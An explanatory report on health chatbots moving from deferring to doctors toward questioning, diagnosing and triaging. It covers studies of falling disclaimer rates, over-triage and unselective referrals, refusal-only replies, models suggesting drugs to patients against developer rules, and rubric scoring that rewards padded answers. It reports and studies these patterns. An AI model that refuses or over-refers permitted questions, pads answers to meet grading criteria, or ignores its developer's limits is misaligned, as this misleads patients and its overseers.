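# Chatbots that question patients and propose diagnoses: the shift away from deferring to doctors, and how to assess its safety

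## What does it mean for a chatbot to act like a clinician?

A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions on almost any subject, including health. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT a healthcare question every day. Chatbots used to respond to many of these questions by warning that they were no substitute for a doctor or by advising the user to see one. Many now answer directly, and some also ask about symptoms, propose diagnoses and advise on how soon to get care.

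Quasi-clinical behaviour is any part of a clinician's work with a patient (questioning, diagnosing, judging urgency, advising on treatment) that a system does without a clinician's licence or duties. Its opposite is deferral, in which the system leaves the clinical judgement to a professional by refusing to answer or by referring the user to one. Both terms depend on what a clinician's work consists of, which an everyday complaint can show. Suppose someone says, "I've had a bad headache since this morning."

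### An ordinary consultation

A doctor would call that sentence the main complaint, meaning the problem as the patient describes it. It gives a rough idea of when the problem started and how severe it is, but leaves out nearly everything a doctor would need to tell a hangover from a brain haemorrhage.

A doctor takes a history by asking about the symptom, its course and the patient's background. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study of an experimental Google system that interviews people about their symptoms, lists the standard questions that medical schools teach: when the symptom began, where it is, what it feels like, how severe it is, what brings it on or eases it, and what else came with it. Background matters too. For a new headache, NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England and Wales, singles out weakened immunity and certain past cancers. *SymptomAI* also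 cites an estimate that the history alone provides the basis for 75–80% of diagnoses. The estimate is a rough guide, since the oldest study behind it dates from 1975, but it explains much of the appeal of a medical chatbot, which can ask questions even though it cannot feel a patient's abdomen.

A clinician next looks for red flags, the symptoms or facts that point to a dangerous condition and call for urgent action. *A rational approach to migraine diagnosis and management in primary care* advises family doctors to do this after the history and physical examination, and before identifying the type of headache. Guidelines differ on which red flags to include. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, which describes a diagnostic aid, extracted 141 features from ten North American guidelines and found seven that came up consistently. These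 included a "thunderclap" onset, signs of irritation of the membranes around the brain (such as a stiff neck), and a loss of function in one part of the body. A conversation can reveal most of the seven, at least in part. Papilloedema, a swelling where the optic nerve enters the eye, is an exception because someone has to look into the eye to see it.

For the patient with the bad headache, the most urgent question is how fast it came on. NICE advises considering further investigation or referral for a sudden headache that peaks within five minutes, and "since this morning" could describe either that or a pain that built up slowly.

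If no red flag turns up, the doctor weighs the likelier explanations. A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of conditions that could account for the symptoms. NICE separates the three main types of headache by features that a patient can mostly report:

- Tension-type headache presses or tightens on both sides of the head, is mild or moderate, and lasts from 30 minutes to continuously.
- Migraine usually throbs, on one side or both, is moderate or severe, gets worse with ordinary activity, and lasts 4 to 72 hours in adults. Nausea or a dislike of light and sound often comes with it.
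- Cluster headache is severe, sits around one eye, and lasts 15 to 180 minutes.

A single pain that has lasted all day fits cluster headache badly. Calling the pain "bad" suggests migraine, though people use the word loosely. Settling on an answer at this point would be a premature diagnosis, meaning one that the available information does not yet support. NICE also classifies headaches by how many days a month they occur. Where a diary would help, it asks for at least eight weeks of entries, which a single conversation cannot supply.

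Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care and where they should get it. *Headaches*, a public advice page from Britain's National Health Service, gives three levels. People who regularly get headaches should see a GP (a family doctor). Those who are also vomiting should ask for an urgent appointment or call 111, the non-emergency line. Anyone whose headache started suddenly and is extremely painful should call 999 or go to an emergency department.

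Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage is advice to seek more. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-BENCH*, a test of chatbot triage, point out that under-triage can delay treatment, while over-triage adds to crowding in emergency departments, which is itself linked to delays and harm. It can be hard to tell from a symptom how urgent a case is. NICE lists sensitivity to light as an ordinary feature of migraine, but the NHS page includes being bothered by bright lights among the reasons to call 999. A clinician can ask about fever, a stiff neck and whether earlier headaches felt the same, but a public checklist has to err towards caution because nobody is there to ask follow-up questions.

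The management plan sets out what to do about the problem and depends heavily on the diagnosis. For a tension-type headache, NICE suggests aspirin, paracetamol or an anti-inflammatory such as ibuprofen. For migraine, it prefers a triptan, which is a migraine drug, with an ordinary painkiller. For cluster headache, it recommends oxygen or a triptan by injection or nasal spray, and tells doctors not to offer paracetamol. The patient's other illnesses and preferences can also change the choice of treatment.

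Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up*, note that most primary-care consultations end without a definitive diagnosis. The last step is therefore safety-netting, in which the doctor tells the patient which changes should make them seek help, and how fast. Roger Neighbour, who coined the term in 1987, framed it as three questions for doctors to ask themselves: what should happen if they are right, how they would find out if they were wrong, and what they would do then. *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations* uses a definition that also covers patients who are only worried about their health. For the headache, the doctor might say that a migraine should be over within three days, and that confusion, a stiff neck or a rash that does not fade under a glass means going to hospital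 immediately.

A chatbot can easily produce those sentences, and text has one advantage: patients can reread it. Friedemann Smith and colleagues recommend giving patients something they can go back to, but they also found that written advice does not replace talking it through. Neighbour's last question is the hardest to hand over to a chatbot, because he assumes the doctor will still be responsible for the patient next week.

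### From refusing to acting

A chatbot's reply can do any or none of this work. The table lists behaviours from least to most clinical, each with an invented reply to the headache message. The medical content follows the NHS and NICE where they cover the point.

| Behaviour | A reply to "I've had a bad headache since this morning" |
|---|---|
| Refusing | "I can't help with medical questions." |
| Disclaiming | "I'm not a medical professional and can't replace one." |
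| Referring | "Please see your GP about this." |
| Giving general information | "Most headaches go away on their own. Common causes include colds, stress, alcohol and not drinking enough." |
| Asking questions | "Did it come on suddenly or build up? Do you have a fever, a stiff neck or any weakness? Have you hit your head recently?" |
| Proposing diagnoses | "This is most likely a migraine. A tension-type headache is the next possibility." |
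| Triaging | "You can look after this at home today. See a GP if it doesn't improve." |
| Recommending treatment | "Take paracetamol or ibuprofen, drink water and rest." |
| Acting | "I've renewed your migraine prescription and sent it to your pharmacy." |

Some of these replies go well beyond the evidence. Diagnosing migraine after eight words from the patient is premature, and the triage advice is based on the assumption that nobody would find a red flag. Acting is the only reply in which the system itself changes something in the world instead of leaving the next step to the user.

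A more clinical reply in the table can be safer than a less clinical one. If the headache became agonising within seconds, a refusal gives the person no guidance, and "see your GP" is under-triage, because the NHS advice for that headache is to call 999. Asking how the headache came on is more clinical than either, and it is the reply in the table most likely to get that person to hospital.

General information can mislead in a similar way. In *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), Florida physician Naheed Ali describes someone who tells a chatbot they are tired all the time and asks which supplements help. Ali expects the chatbot to list iron, B12 and vitamin D, and perhaps not to mention thyroid problems, sleep apnoea or depression. This is a prediction, not a test result, but it is plausible because a chatbot may simply answer the question about supplements,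 whereas a clinician would treat the tiredness as the main complaint.

These behaviours can also occur together. A single reply can propose migraine, recommend ibuprofen and send the user to a GP. A reply can also refer the user without a disclaimer, or diagnose after giving one. Disclaimers have become rarer, but counting them does not measure how often chatbots diagnose.

In May 2026, Hua and colleagues typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT, with no other instructions. The reply began with self-care (sit down, sip water, do not drive), followed by a long list of symptoms that would justify calling 911, common causes such as dehydration and low blood sugar, and finally several questions. This one answer covers at least four rows of the table. Hua and colleagues argue that ChatGPT should have asked for more information and added a brief precaution, and that a dizzy person might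 never reach questions placed at the end. They do not fault the medical content.

A disclaimer can also cover a whole product. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT Health, a feature that draws on users' medical records, described the tool as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", Smithsonian Magazine reported. This statement of purpose may affect whether the law treats the product as a medical device, but the only way to find out what a particular reply does to a particular user is to read the reply.

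### Older symptom checkers

Software that questions patients is older than language models. In a rule-based symptom checker, people write the questions and rules in advance. The user enters a symptom, answers the questions the rules select, and gets a list of possible conditions, a level of urgency, or both. Researchers tested these tools on written patient cases, called vignettes, and checked whether they correctly assigned each case to emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. The tools did poorly, and Breda and colleagues put the diagnostic accuracy of traditional checkers at between 20% and 40%.

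In a free conversation, the questions aren't set in advance. The user chooses what to mention, and the model may ask nothing unless a developer has instructed it to conduct an interview. Breda and colleagues describe this user-guided pattern as the default in most consumer chatbots. A developer can restore some of the structure, so the difference between a free conversation and a structured interview is one of degree. In Breda and colleagues' own system, one version asked a fixed set of questions regardless of the user's answers, another could skip irrelevant questions, and two others chose which questions to ask.

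A chatbot also answers in prose, which is harder to mark right or wrong than the single urgency category a symptom checker returns. The dizziness reply, for example, contained both advice for staying at home and advice for calling an ambulance. To score such answers, Hua and colleagues first needed a second model to sort each one by the action it communicated: give more information, look after yourself, see a clinician, or get urgent care.

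### How many people ask, and for what

Independent polls have found that about a third of American adults use chatbots for health. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year. Its May poll found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024 (KFF, 2026). In June, the Pew Research Center found from a larger sample of 3,488 that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

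OpenAI's figures are higher and need more careful interpretation. Its report cites a company survey in which three in five American adults had used AI for their health or healthcare within three months, nearly double KFF's figure for a whole year. OpenAI also counts many non-clinical uses, including the 1.6 to 1.9 million messages about health insurance that ChatGPT users send each week in the United States alone. Hua and colleagues cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, which found that nearly one in five involved a personal symptom or condition.

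Useful figures on quasi-clinical behaviour separate the tasks people use AI for. KFF found that 27% of adults had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about conditions, 19% to understand and compare treatments, and 16% to help decide whether to seek care. The 27% includes both people reading about an illness and people trying to work out whether they have it. Kikuchi and colleagues at Pew asked about diagnosis directly, and a quarter of American adults said they use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. In an overlapping group, 15% said they use them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

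The public is much warier of AI inside the clinic. Using the same June survey, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* that 60% would be uncomfortable with AI in their own healthcare for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% would be comfortable. The question was about doctors using AI, so this result is compatible with the finding that a quarter consult a chatbot at home. People may well accept AI's opinion as a supplement to their doctor's but object to their doctor relying on it. Openness also varies with income. Among upper-income adults, 86% would accept AI handling prescription refills, alone or with human review, compared with 59% of lower-income adults.

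Of those who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Some of the rest presumably didn't need to. Among all adults under 30, 21% had asked AI about a physical health matter and not followed up, about twice the share of older adults.

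## Have chatbots stopped deferring to doctors?

Some of the people who never followed up may have asked a chatbot that didn't tell them to. Recent tests suggest this would be unusual, because most current models advise seeing a professional in nearly all their answers to patients. However, many models no longer say that they are not doctors, and the best-known evidence of a shift away from deferral measures only how often models include that disclaimer.

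### The fall in disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested 17 language models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions. The question set, PRISM-Q, came largely from common Google searches and the symptom checkers of WebMD and the Mayo Clinic, with 100 questions in each of five categories: managing and treating symptoms, emergencies, drug safety and interactions, mental health, and test results. Models that accept images were also given 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, each with a question such as "What does my mammogram mean?" Every model received each question or image three times.

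The researchers defined a disclaimer as an explicit statement that the model is not a licensed medical professional and that its answer should not replace professional advice. They searched the answers for phrases such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" and also reviewed the answers by hand. The table gives the results for the text questions. The years shown are when the models were released; all the testing took place between February and April 2025.

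| Release year | Models | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | Rates reported for individual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, Grok Beta 6% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 0% |

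Disclaimers clearly became less common, but the yearly averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from a single model. Sharma and colleagues fitted a straight line to the four averages and found a fall of 8.1 percentage points a year (p = 0.028), but four points are very few for estimating a trend, and the line is already below zero in 2025. The 2024 average depends heavily on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. If it is a plain mean, as the 2023 and 2025 averages are, the other eight models averaged only about 1.3%. Most developers had therefore almost stopped including disclaimers in text answers by 2024, and Google did the same with its next generation of models.

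Comparing successive models from the same developer gives firmer evidence. Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 99% of its answers about test results, while Gemini 2.0 Flash included none. The rate for OpenAI's models fell from 26.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to zero with GPT-4.5.

Even at the starting point, GPT-3.5 Turbo left out the disclaimer in about three answers out of four. It included one in 80.7% of answers on mental health, but in only 27.3% on symptoms, 13.7% on emergencies, 9.6% on test results and 0.3% on drug safety. By 2025, none of the four models tested gave any disclaimers on emergencies, drug safety or test results. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers may focus their policies on emotionally sensitive subjects and underestimate the risk of clinical errors, though the researchers had no access to the design decisions behind the change.

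### A doubtful figure for images

For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them on 3.1% of skin images and on no mammograms or X-rays, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none at all. These twelve rates, one for each model and image type, average 10.4%.

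The same calculation for 2023 gives 20.0%, close to the published 19.6%, so an unusual averaging method probably doesn't explain the gap, though a misplaced decimal point might. Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* reports that the journal version of October 2025 still gives 1.05%. If 10.4% is right, image disclaimers roughly halved in two years, and almost all the remaining ones came from one Google model.

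Models were more likely to add a disclaimer when an image showed something serious. GPT-4 Turbo added one for 52% of mammograms in the most suspicious category, compared with 34% of all mammograms.

Sharma and colleagues also found that the models that read images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. The correlation was −0.64 (p = 0.010), where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. It was −0.70 for mammograms, but it was not statistically significant for skin images (−0.47) or chest X-rays (−0.48). The researchers consider the pattern a safety concern because even an accurate model makes mistakes, and users may trust it too much without a warning. However, newer models tend to be more accurate and to give fewer disclaimers, so release date alone could produce the correlation. Comparing models also doesn't show whether any one model leaves out the disclaimer when it is more likely to be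 right.

### Referrals have mostly survived

Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count phrases such as "I suggest you consult your physician" as disclaimers, so an answer could tell the user to see a doctor and still be recorded as having none.

In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025 on 227 questions that patients with undiagnosed symptoms had sent to online doctors. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, either outright or if the symptoms persisted or got worse. Grok 3, which had given no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' test, told the user outright to see a professional in 89% of its answers. On the most urgent questions, 156 of the four models' 160 answers did so.

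These referrals were not very selective. Three of the four models also gave an outright referral to most people whose symptoms the human raters considered suitable for self-care or a delayed visit. The study can't show how often a referral came with a disclaimer, because Reis and colleagues put both on a single five-point scale and recorded only the highest category in each answer.

OpenAI's models provide the longest record of how referral has changed. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 of them on 45 real cases, ten times each. For each case, the model had to choose emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose too urgent a level in 55% of its answers. The share was 21% for o4-mini-high, tested in April 2025, but 48% for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning setting, tested in January 2026. Most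 of the errors across all models were on cases that needed only self-care. Because the prompt forced a choice, the experiment measures how inclined a model is to send people to a doctor, not what it would say in an ordinary chat. By that measure, OpenAI's models became less inclined to refer and then more inclined again.

The largest count from 2026 covers only mental health. For *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 cases, each in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, and a patient describing themselves. They asked 41 models five treatment questions about each version, repeating each question three times, and used one of those models, GPT-5.6 Luna, to check all 35,055 answers separately for referrals and for disclaimers. Overall, 85% of answers advised consulting a professional and 11% contained a disclaimer.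 In answers to patients, the shares were 95% and 14%. The table shows the rates in answers to patients for some of the models.

| Model | Developer | Advised consulting a professional | Gave a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | 94% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 95% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 99% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 94% | 62% |
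| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 98% | 56% |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Alibaba | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 100% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral | 62% | 1% |

Disclaimers appeared in fewer than 2% of answers from 21 of the 41 models, but a few models still used them in around half of their answers or more. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across developers or generations. Several later models had lower rates than earlier ones from the same company, but the rate for Alibaba's models rose from 2% (Qwen Flash) to 91%, then fell to 4%.

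The referral rates are less certain than the disclaimer rates. In a sample of answers that both coded, people found a referral in 74% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 85%. The human coders also often disagreed with one another about referrals. Their agreement was 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.79 for disclaimers.

### Referring and advising at once

Telling someone to see a doctor counts as deferral only if the answer doesn't make the clinical judgement itself. *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark for medical answers in two languages, scores deflection and disclaimers on separate scales. An answer that deals directly with the medical question gets the lowest deflection score, and one that offers a referral with no medical content gets the highest.

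Most of the answers that Flathers and colleagues collected combined advice with referral. Across all three versions of the cases, the answers named an average of 14 treatments or other resources each and recommended the great majority of them. A patient might read a list of therapies, drugs and apps, followed by a line about talking to a doctor. Even for a case of ordinary stress that needed no treatment, 64% of answers advised consulting a professional.

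Models did leave more to the professional when a patient was asking, though counting referrals doesn't show this. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug approved in the US for binge-eating disorder. When asked only what they would recommend, models suggested it in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, the figure rose to 79%. Models rarely gave patients or relatives a dose (4 of 265 mentions) and usually brought up a prescriber (191 of 265). The clinician versions of the question always named the diagnosis, while most patient versions only described symptoms, which may explain some of the difference.

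An answer can also include a referral simply because it lists almost every level of care. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, counted how many of five levels appeared in answers to patients' questions: self-care, routine follow-up, urgent follow-up, the emergency department and calling 911. GPT-5.4's answers named about four of the five on average, and GPT-5.3's about three. The dizziness reply that Hua and colleagues criticised seems fairly typical in this respect. Counting it as a referral would be correct, but would be little evidence of whether the user knew what to do next.

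### The same model with very different rates

Disclaimer rates can differ so much between studies that a trend drawn across them would be meaningless. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers to Sharma and colleagues' mental-health questions, but in only 12% of its answers to the patients in Flathers and colleagues' cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them in 2% of its answers in the same cases, yet *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports health disclaimers in all of that model's text answers about low back pain. With images, *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, while Sharma and colleagues found them in at most 11.7% of the answers that versions of GPT-4o gave about mammograms.

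Differences in wording, subject and definition could all contribute to the studies' differing results. In the back-pain study, ten chatbots gave disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers and 28% of image answers, whereas Sharma and colleagues generally found more disclaimers on images than on text.

The change in Grok between studies does look like a real reversal. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers on any of Sharma and colleagues' questions, including the 100 on mental health, but Grok 4.3 gave them to 56% of the patients in Flathers and colleagues' study. A broader definition of "disclaimer" in the later study probably doesn't explain the rise, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only language model in both studies, had a much lower disclaimer rate in the later one.

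Most of these researchers also tested models through an application programming interface (API), which software developers use, rather than the apps that patients use. Pu and colleagues put 50 patient questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 both ways to measure the difference. They looked for sentences in which the model used "I can't" or "I cannot" to limit its own role or abilities. With GPT-5.4, these appeared in 42% of API answers and 25% of ChatGPT answers. With GPT-5.3, the rates were 10% and 6%, a gap that could be chance, and in ChatGPT Health the rate was under 1%.

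Testing GPT-5.4 through the API would therefore have overstated how often ChatGPT users saw such a sentence. But none of these counts include the apps' own warnings. Flathers and colleagues note that developers remind users in the product itself not to rely on it for medical decisions. These reminders are the same whether someone asks about a cold or a stroke.

It is also unclear how much disclaimers protect people. Sharma and colleagues want developers to put one on every medical answer and adapt it to how serious the case is. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which disclaimers had little effect on users, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional.

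### Questions and diagnoses

A chatbot that did more of a clinician's work would ask more questions and propose more diagnoses. There is much less evidence on either of these than on disclaimers.

Pu and colleagues counted how often an answer asked the user for more information, without any instruction to do so:

| Model | API | ChatGPT | ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 54% | 76% | 91% |
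| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 52% | not tested |

These rates show that current models often ask for details unprompted, but not that they take a history before giving advice, because a closing invitation to share more details counts as much as a question about a red flag. Each test also ended after one answer, so it didn't measure how the models would use a reply.

It is harder to say whether models ask more questions than they used to. In Breda and colleagues' study, the basic version of Gemini 2.0 Flash left users to volunteer information. That makes a rise plausible, but the model, the users and the setting were all different. Older models could also ask many questions when the task called for it. In the study of hip X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro requested more clinical details in 98% of its answers, and GPT-4o and Claude did so in about 61%.

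None of these studies counts volunteered diagnoses separately. Pu and colleagues come closest. They found that each answer included an average of six to seven conditions, tests, treatments or specialist referrals that the patient had not mentioned. They counted all four together, so an answer that suggested three blood tests would score the same as one that proposed three diseases. They also tested only two model versions, both from 2026, so there is no earlier rate to compare. The claim that chatbots now diagnose more readily than they did in 2022 therefore rests on individual replies, such as ChatGPT's list of possible causes for dizziness.

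Much of the material for a first count already exists. In ten of Flathers and colleagues' cases, the patient describes symptoms of a psychiatric condition without naming it. 41 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to some of the newest, gave 6,150 answers to those cases, and the researchers plan to release them all. Someone could then count how often each model named a condition that the patient had not.

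## Why did developers move away from deferral?

Disclaimers became rare while referrals mostly remained, and OpenAI's written instructions to its models allow both. OpenAI has published several versions of these instructions since 2024, along with rules for its users and announcements of its health products. These documents show what OpenAI wants from a medical answer, but they don't explain why models from Google and xAI also lost their disclaimers.

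### OpenAI's instructions to its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI said it intended researchers and data labellers to use the first draft (2024) as a guide when creating data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of replies to adjust the model. On medical, legal and financial topics, OpenAI wanted the model to give information "without providing regulated advice". In any disclaimer, the model was to say briefly that it could not give the advice requested and recommend a professional as appropriate.

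OpenAI reworded this guidance in the February 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*. The model now had to avoid "definitive advice" of the kind a licensed professional should give, which leaves room for tentative advice. It also had to include a concise disclaimer, defined as a statement that the model is not a professional "and/or" a recommendation to seek qualified help. The new rule is firmer in one respect, because the 2024 draft described what a disclaimer should contain without clearly requiring one. But a model can now satisfy the rule with a referral alone. OpenAI kept the passage unchanged in the October 2025 edition.

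An example in both 2025 editions shows how far a model may go toward a diagnosis. A user gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly, and asks what is wrong. OpenAI marks "You have orthostatic hypotension" (a drop in blood pressure on standing) as a violation. The approved reply gives orthostatic hypotension as the typical explanation, lists possible causes such as dehydration and certain medications, and suggests standing up slowly. It also recommends seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe.

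The approved reply therefore proposes a diagnosis, recommends a remedy and makes a conditional referral. It differs from the violation mainly in how certain it sounds. It contains no statement that the model isn't a doctor, so Sharma and colleagues would have recorded it as having no disclaimer. It also contains no questions, although a clinician would want to know which medicines the person takes.

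OpenAI also rejects some replies that do little except defer. In one example, a user asks whether to buy a particular share. The reply marked as a violation opens by saying that the model is not a licensed financial advisor, then lists some general considerations. The approved reply also declines to give direct advice, but it offers to find analyst reports and set out the arguments on each side. In another example, a user says they might kill themselves. OpenAI marks "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" as a violation, even though a helpline number follows. The approved reply omits the disclaimer, offers sympathy, and refers the user to emergency services and two crisis lines.

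The instructions for mental health are stricter in another way, as OpenAI tells its models to avoid diagnosing patients or recommending specific treatments or medication. Models don't necessarily behave this way. In Flathers and colleagues' binge-eating case, most answers to patients who asked about medication suggested a specific drug, though the models came from many developers.

The Model Spec also came too late to have started the decline in disclaimers, which were already uncommon in OpenAI's 2023 models. In May 2024, OpenAI said it had not yet used the document in its current form, but had drawn parts of it from documentation already used in training. The Model Spec may therefore partly describe what OpenAI was already doing.

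OpenAI explained the February 2025 revision in an update to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), saying the revision supported people's freedom to use AI "without arbitrary restrictions" while keeping guardrails against real harm. The update did not mention medicine.

### Stricter rules for users, and a health product

OpenAI set more cautious rules for its users than for its models. After the company updated its usage policies on 29 October 2025, rumours spread that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice. CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice* reported that users could not use the service for "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

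The clause already appears in a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed on 3 October, so it was not new. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of medical AI, said in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* that ChatGPT was never meant to replace expert advice but could still help people understand complex medical topics. The company said the model's behaviour had not changed.

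The clause restricts how people may use an answer, so the model can still answer freely. Leong, a commentator quoted in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, thought OpenAI intended to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. OpenAI did not respond when Bloomberg Law asked about its intent.

Ten weeks after the October update, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, whose main attraction was tailored answers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) invited users to connect their medical records and wellness apps so that ChatGPT could answer questions such as "How's my cholesterol trending?" Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) called it the company's biggest push yet into healthcare. OpenAI's position was that the product was not for diagnosis or treatment. That position depends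 on classing a personal explanation of someone's test results as information rather than as tailored advice that requires a licence.

OpenAI then made health conversations much less separate from ordinary ones. Among early users, more than 70% of health conversations happened outside the separate health space. When the company opened the feature to American adults in July, it let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of taking a recent injury into account when planning a family weekend.

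OpenAI also began to advertise some clinical skills directly. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) said that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the model for free users, had improved at asking for relevant context and recognising when someone may need urgent care. In a clinic, these would be parts of history taking and triage. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced the model's replacement less than two months later.

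### How scoring replies can change them

OpenAI measures these skills with rubrics, which are scoring criteria written by physicians. Its best-known set is HealthBench, released in May 2025. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and its seven themes include emergency referrals and seeking context (National Law Review, *HealthBench*). A second model, the grader, checks whether a reply meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*).

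TechRound describes a conversation with someone who has found a neighbour on the floor, breathing but unresponsive. The reply has to tell the user to call the emergency number, open the neighbour's airway, put the neighbour in the recovery position and be ready to start CPR. The sample reply earned 77% of the points.

A small invented rubric for "I've had a bad headache since this morning" shows what this kind of scoring favours. Consider two replies:

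- **Deferring:** "I'm not a doctor and can't diagnose headaches. Please see your GP."
- **Questioning:** "Did it come on suddenly, and do you have a fever or a stiff neck? If it was sudden and extremely painful, call 999 now."

| Criterion | Points available | Deferring reply | Questioning reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how quickly the headache came on | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Asks about another red flag | 4 | 0 | 4 |
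| Advises calling 999 if the headache was sudden and extremely painful | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Recommends seeing a GP | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| States a diagnosis as certain | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | **20** | **3/20 = 15%** | **17/20 = 85%** |

The questioning reply scores 85%. Adding "See your GP if it doesn't improve" would raise its score to 100%, while adding "You have a migraine" instead would lower it to 55%. Adding "I'm not a doctor" would make no difference, because no criterion mentions disclaimers. If the physicians had made a disclaimer worth 5 points, the reply would score 68% without one and 88% with one. Whether a disclaimer improves the score therefore depends on the criteria the physicians choose.

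A developer can use such scores for reinforcement learning or for selection. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same message and the grader scores each one. Training then makes replies that scored above the average more likely and the others less likely. With only the two replies above, the average is 50%, so the questioning reply is 35 points above it and the deferring reply 35 below. Repeating this over many conversations can make the model habitually write the kind of reply the rubric scores higher. In selection, the developer compares several trained versions and releases the one that scores best. Selection is less powerful because it can only choose among behaviours that one of the versions already has.

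Neither method would necessarily remove disclaimers just because they earn no points. But if "I'm not a doctor" tends to appear in replies that say little else, training against those replies would also make the sentence rarer, even if nobody intended that. Referrals would remain because physicians give points for them.

Scoring each criterion separately can also encourage long answers. A reply that mentions self-care, a GP visit and an ambulance may meet more criteria than one that recommends only the right level of care. This might help explain why GPT-5.4's answers to Pu and colleagues listed so many levels of care. A question can also earn its points as soon as the model asks it, even if the model wouldn't use the answer well. Physicians can write penalties for both faults, but only if they anticipate them.

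### What OpenAI has disclosed about its training

OpenAI has confirmed some of this process. By June 2026, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example replies, and OpenAI said it turns their feedback into rubrics that help researchers measure its models. In January, OpenAI said the physicians' work had shaped how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician, and that this approach was "built directly into the model". In July, it said it used "dedicated training" to improve health conversations.

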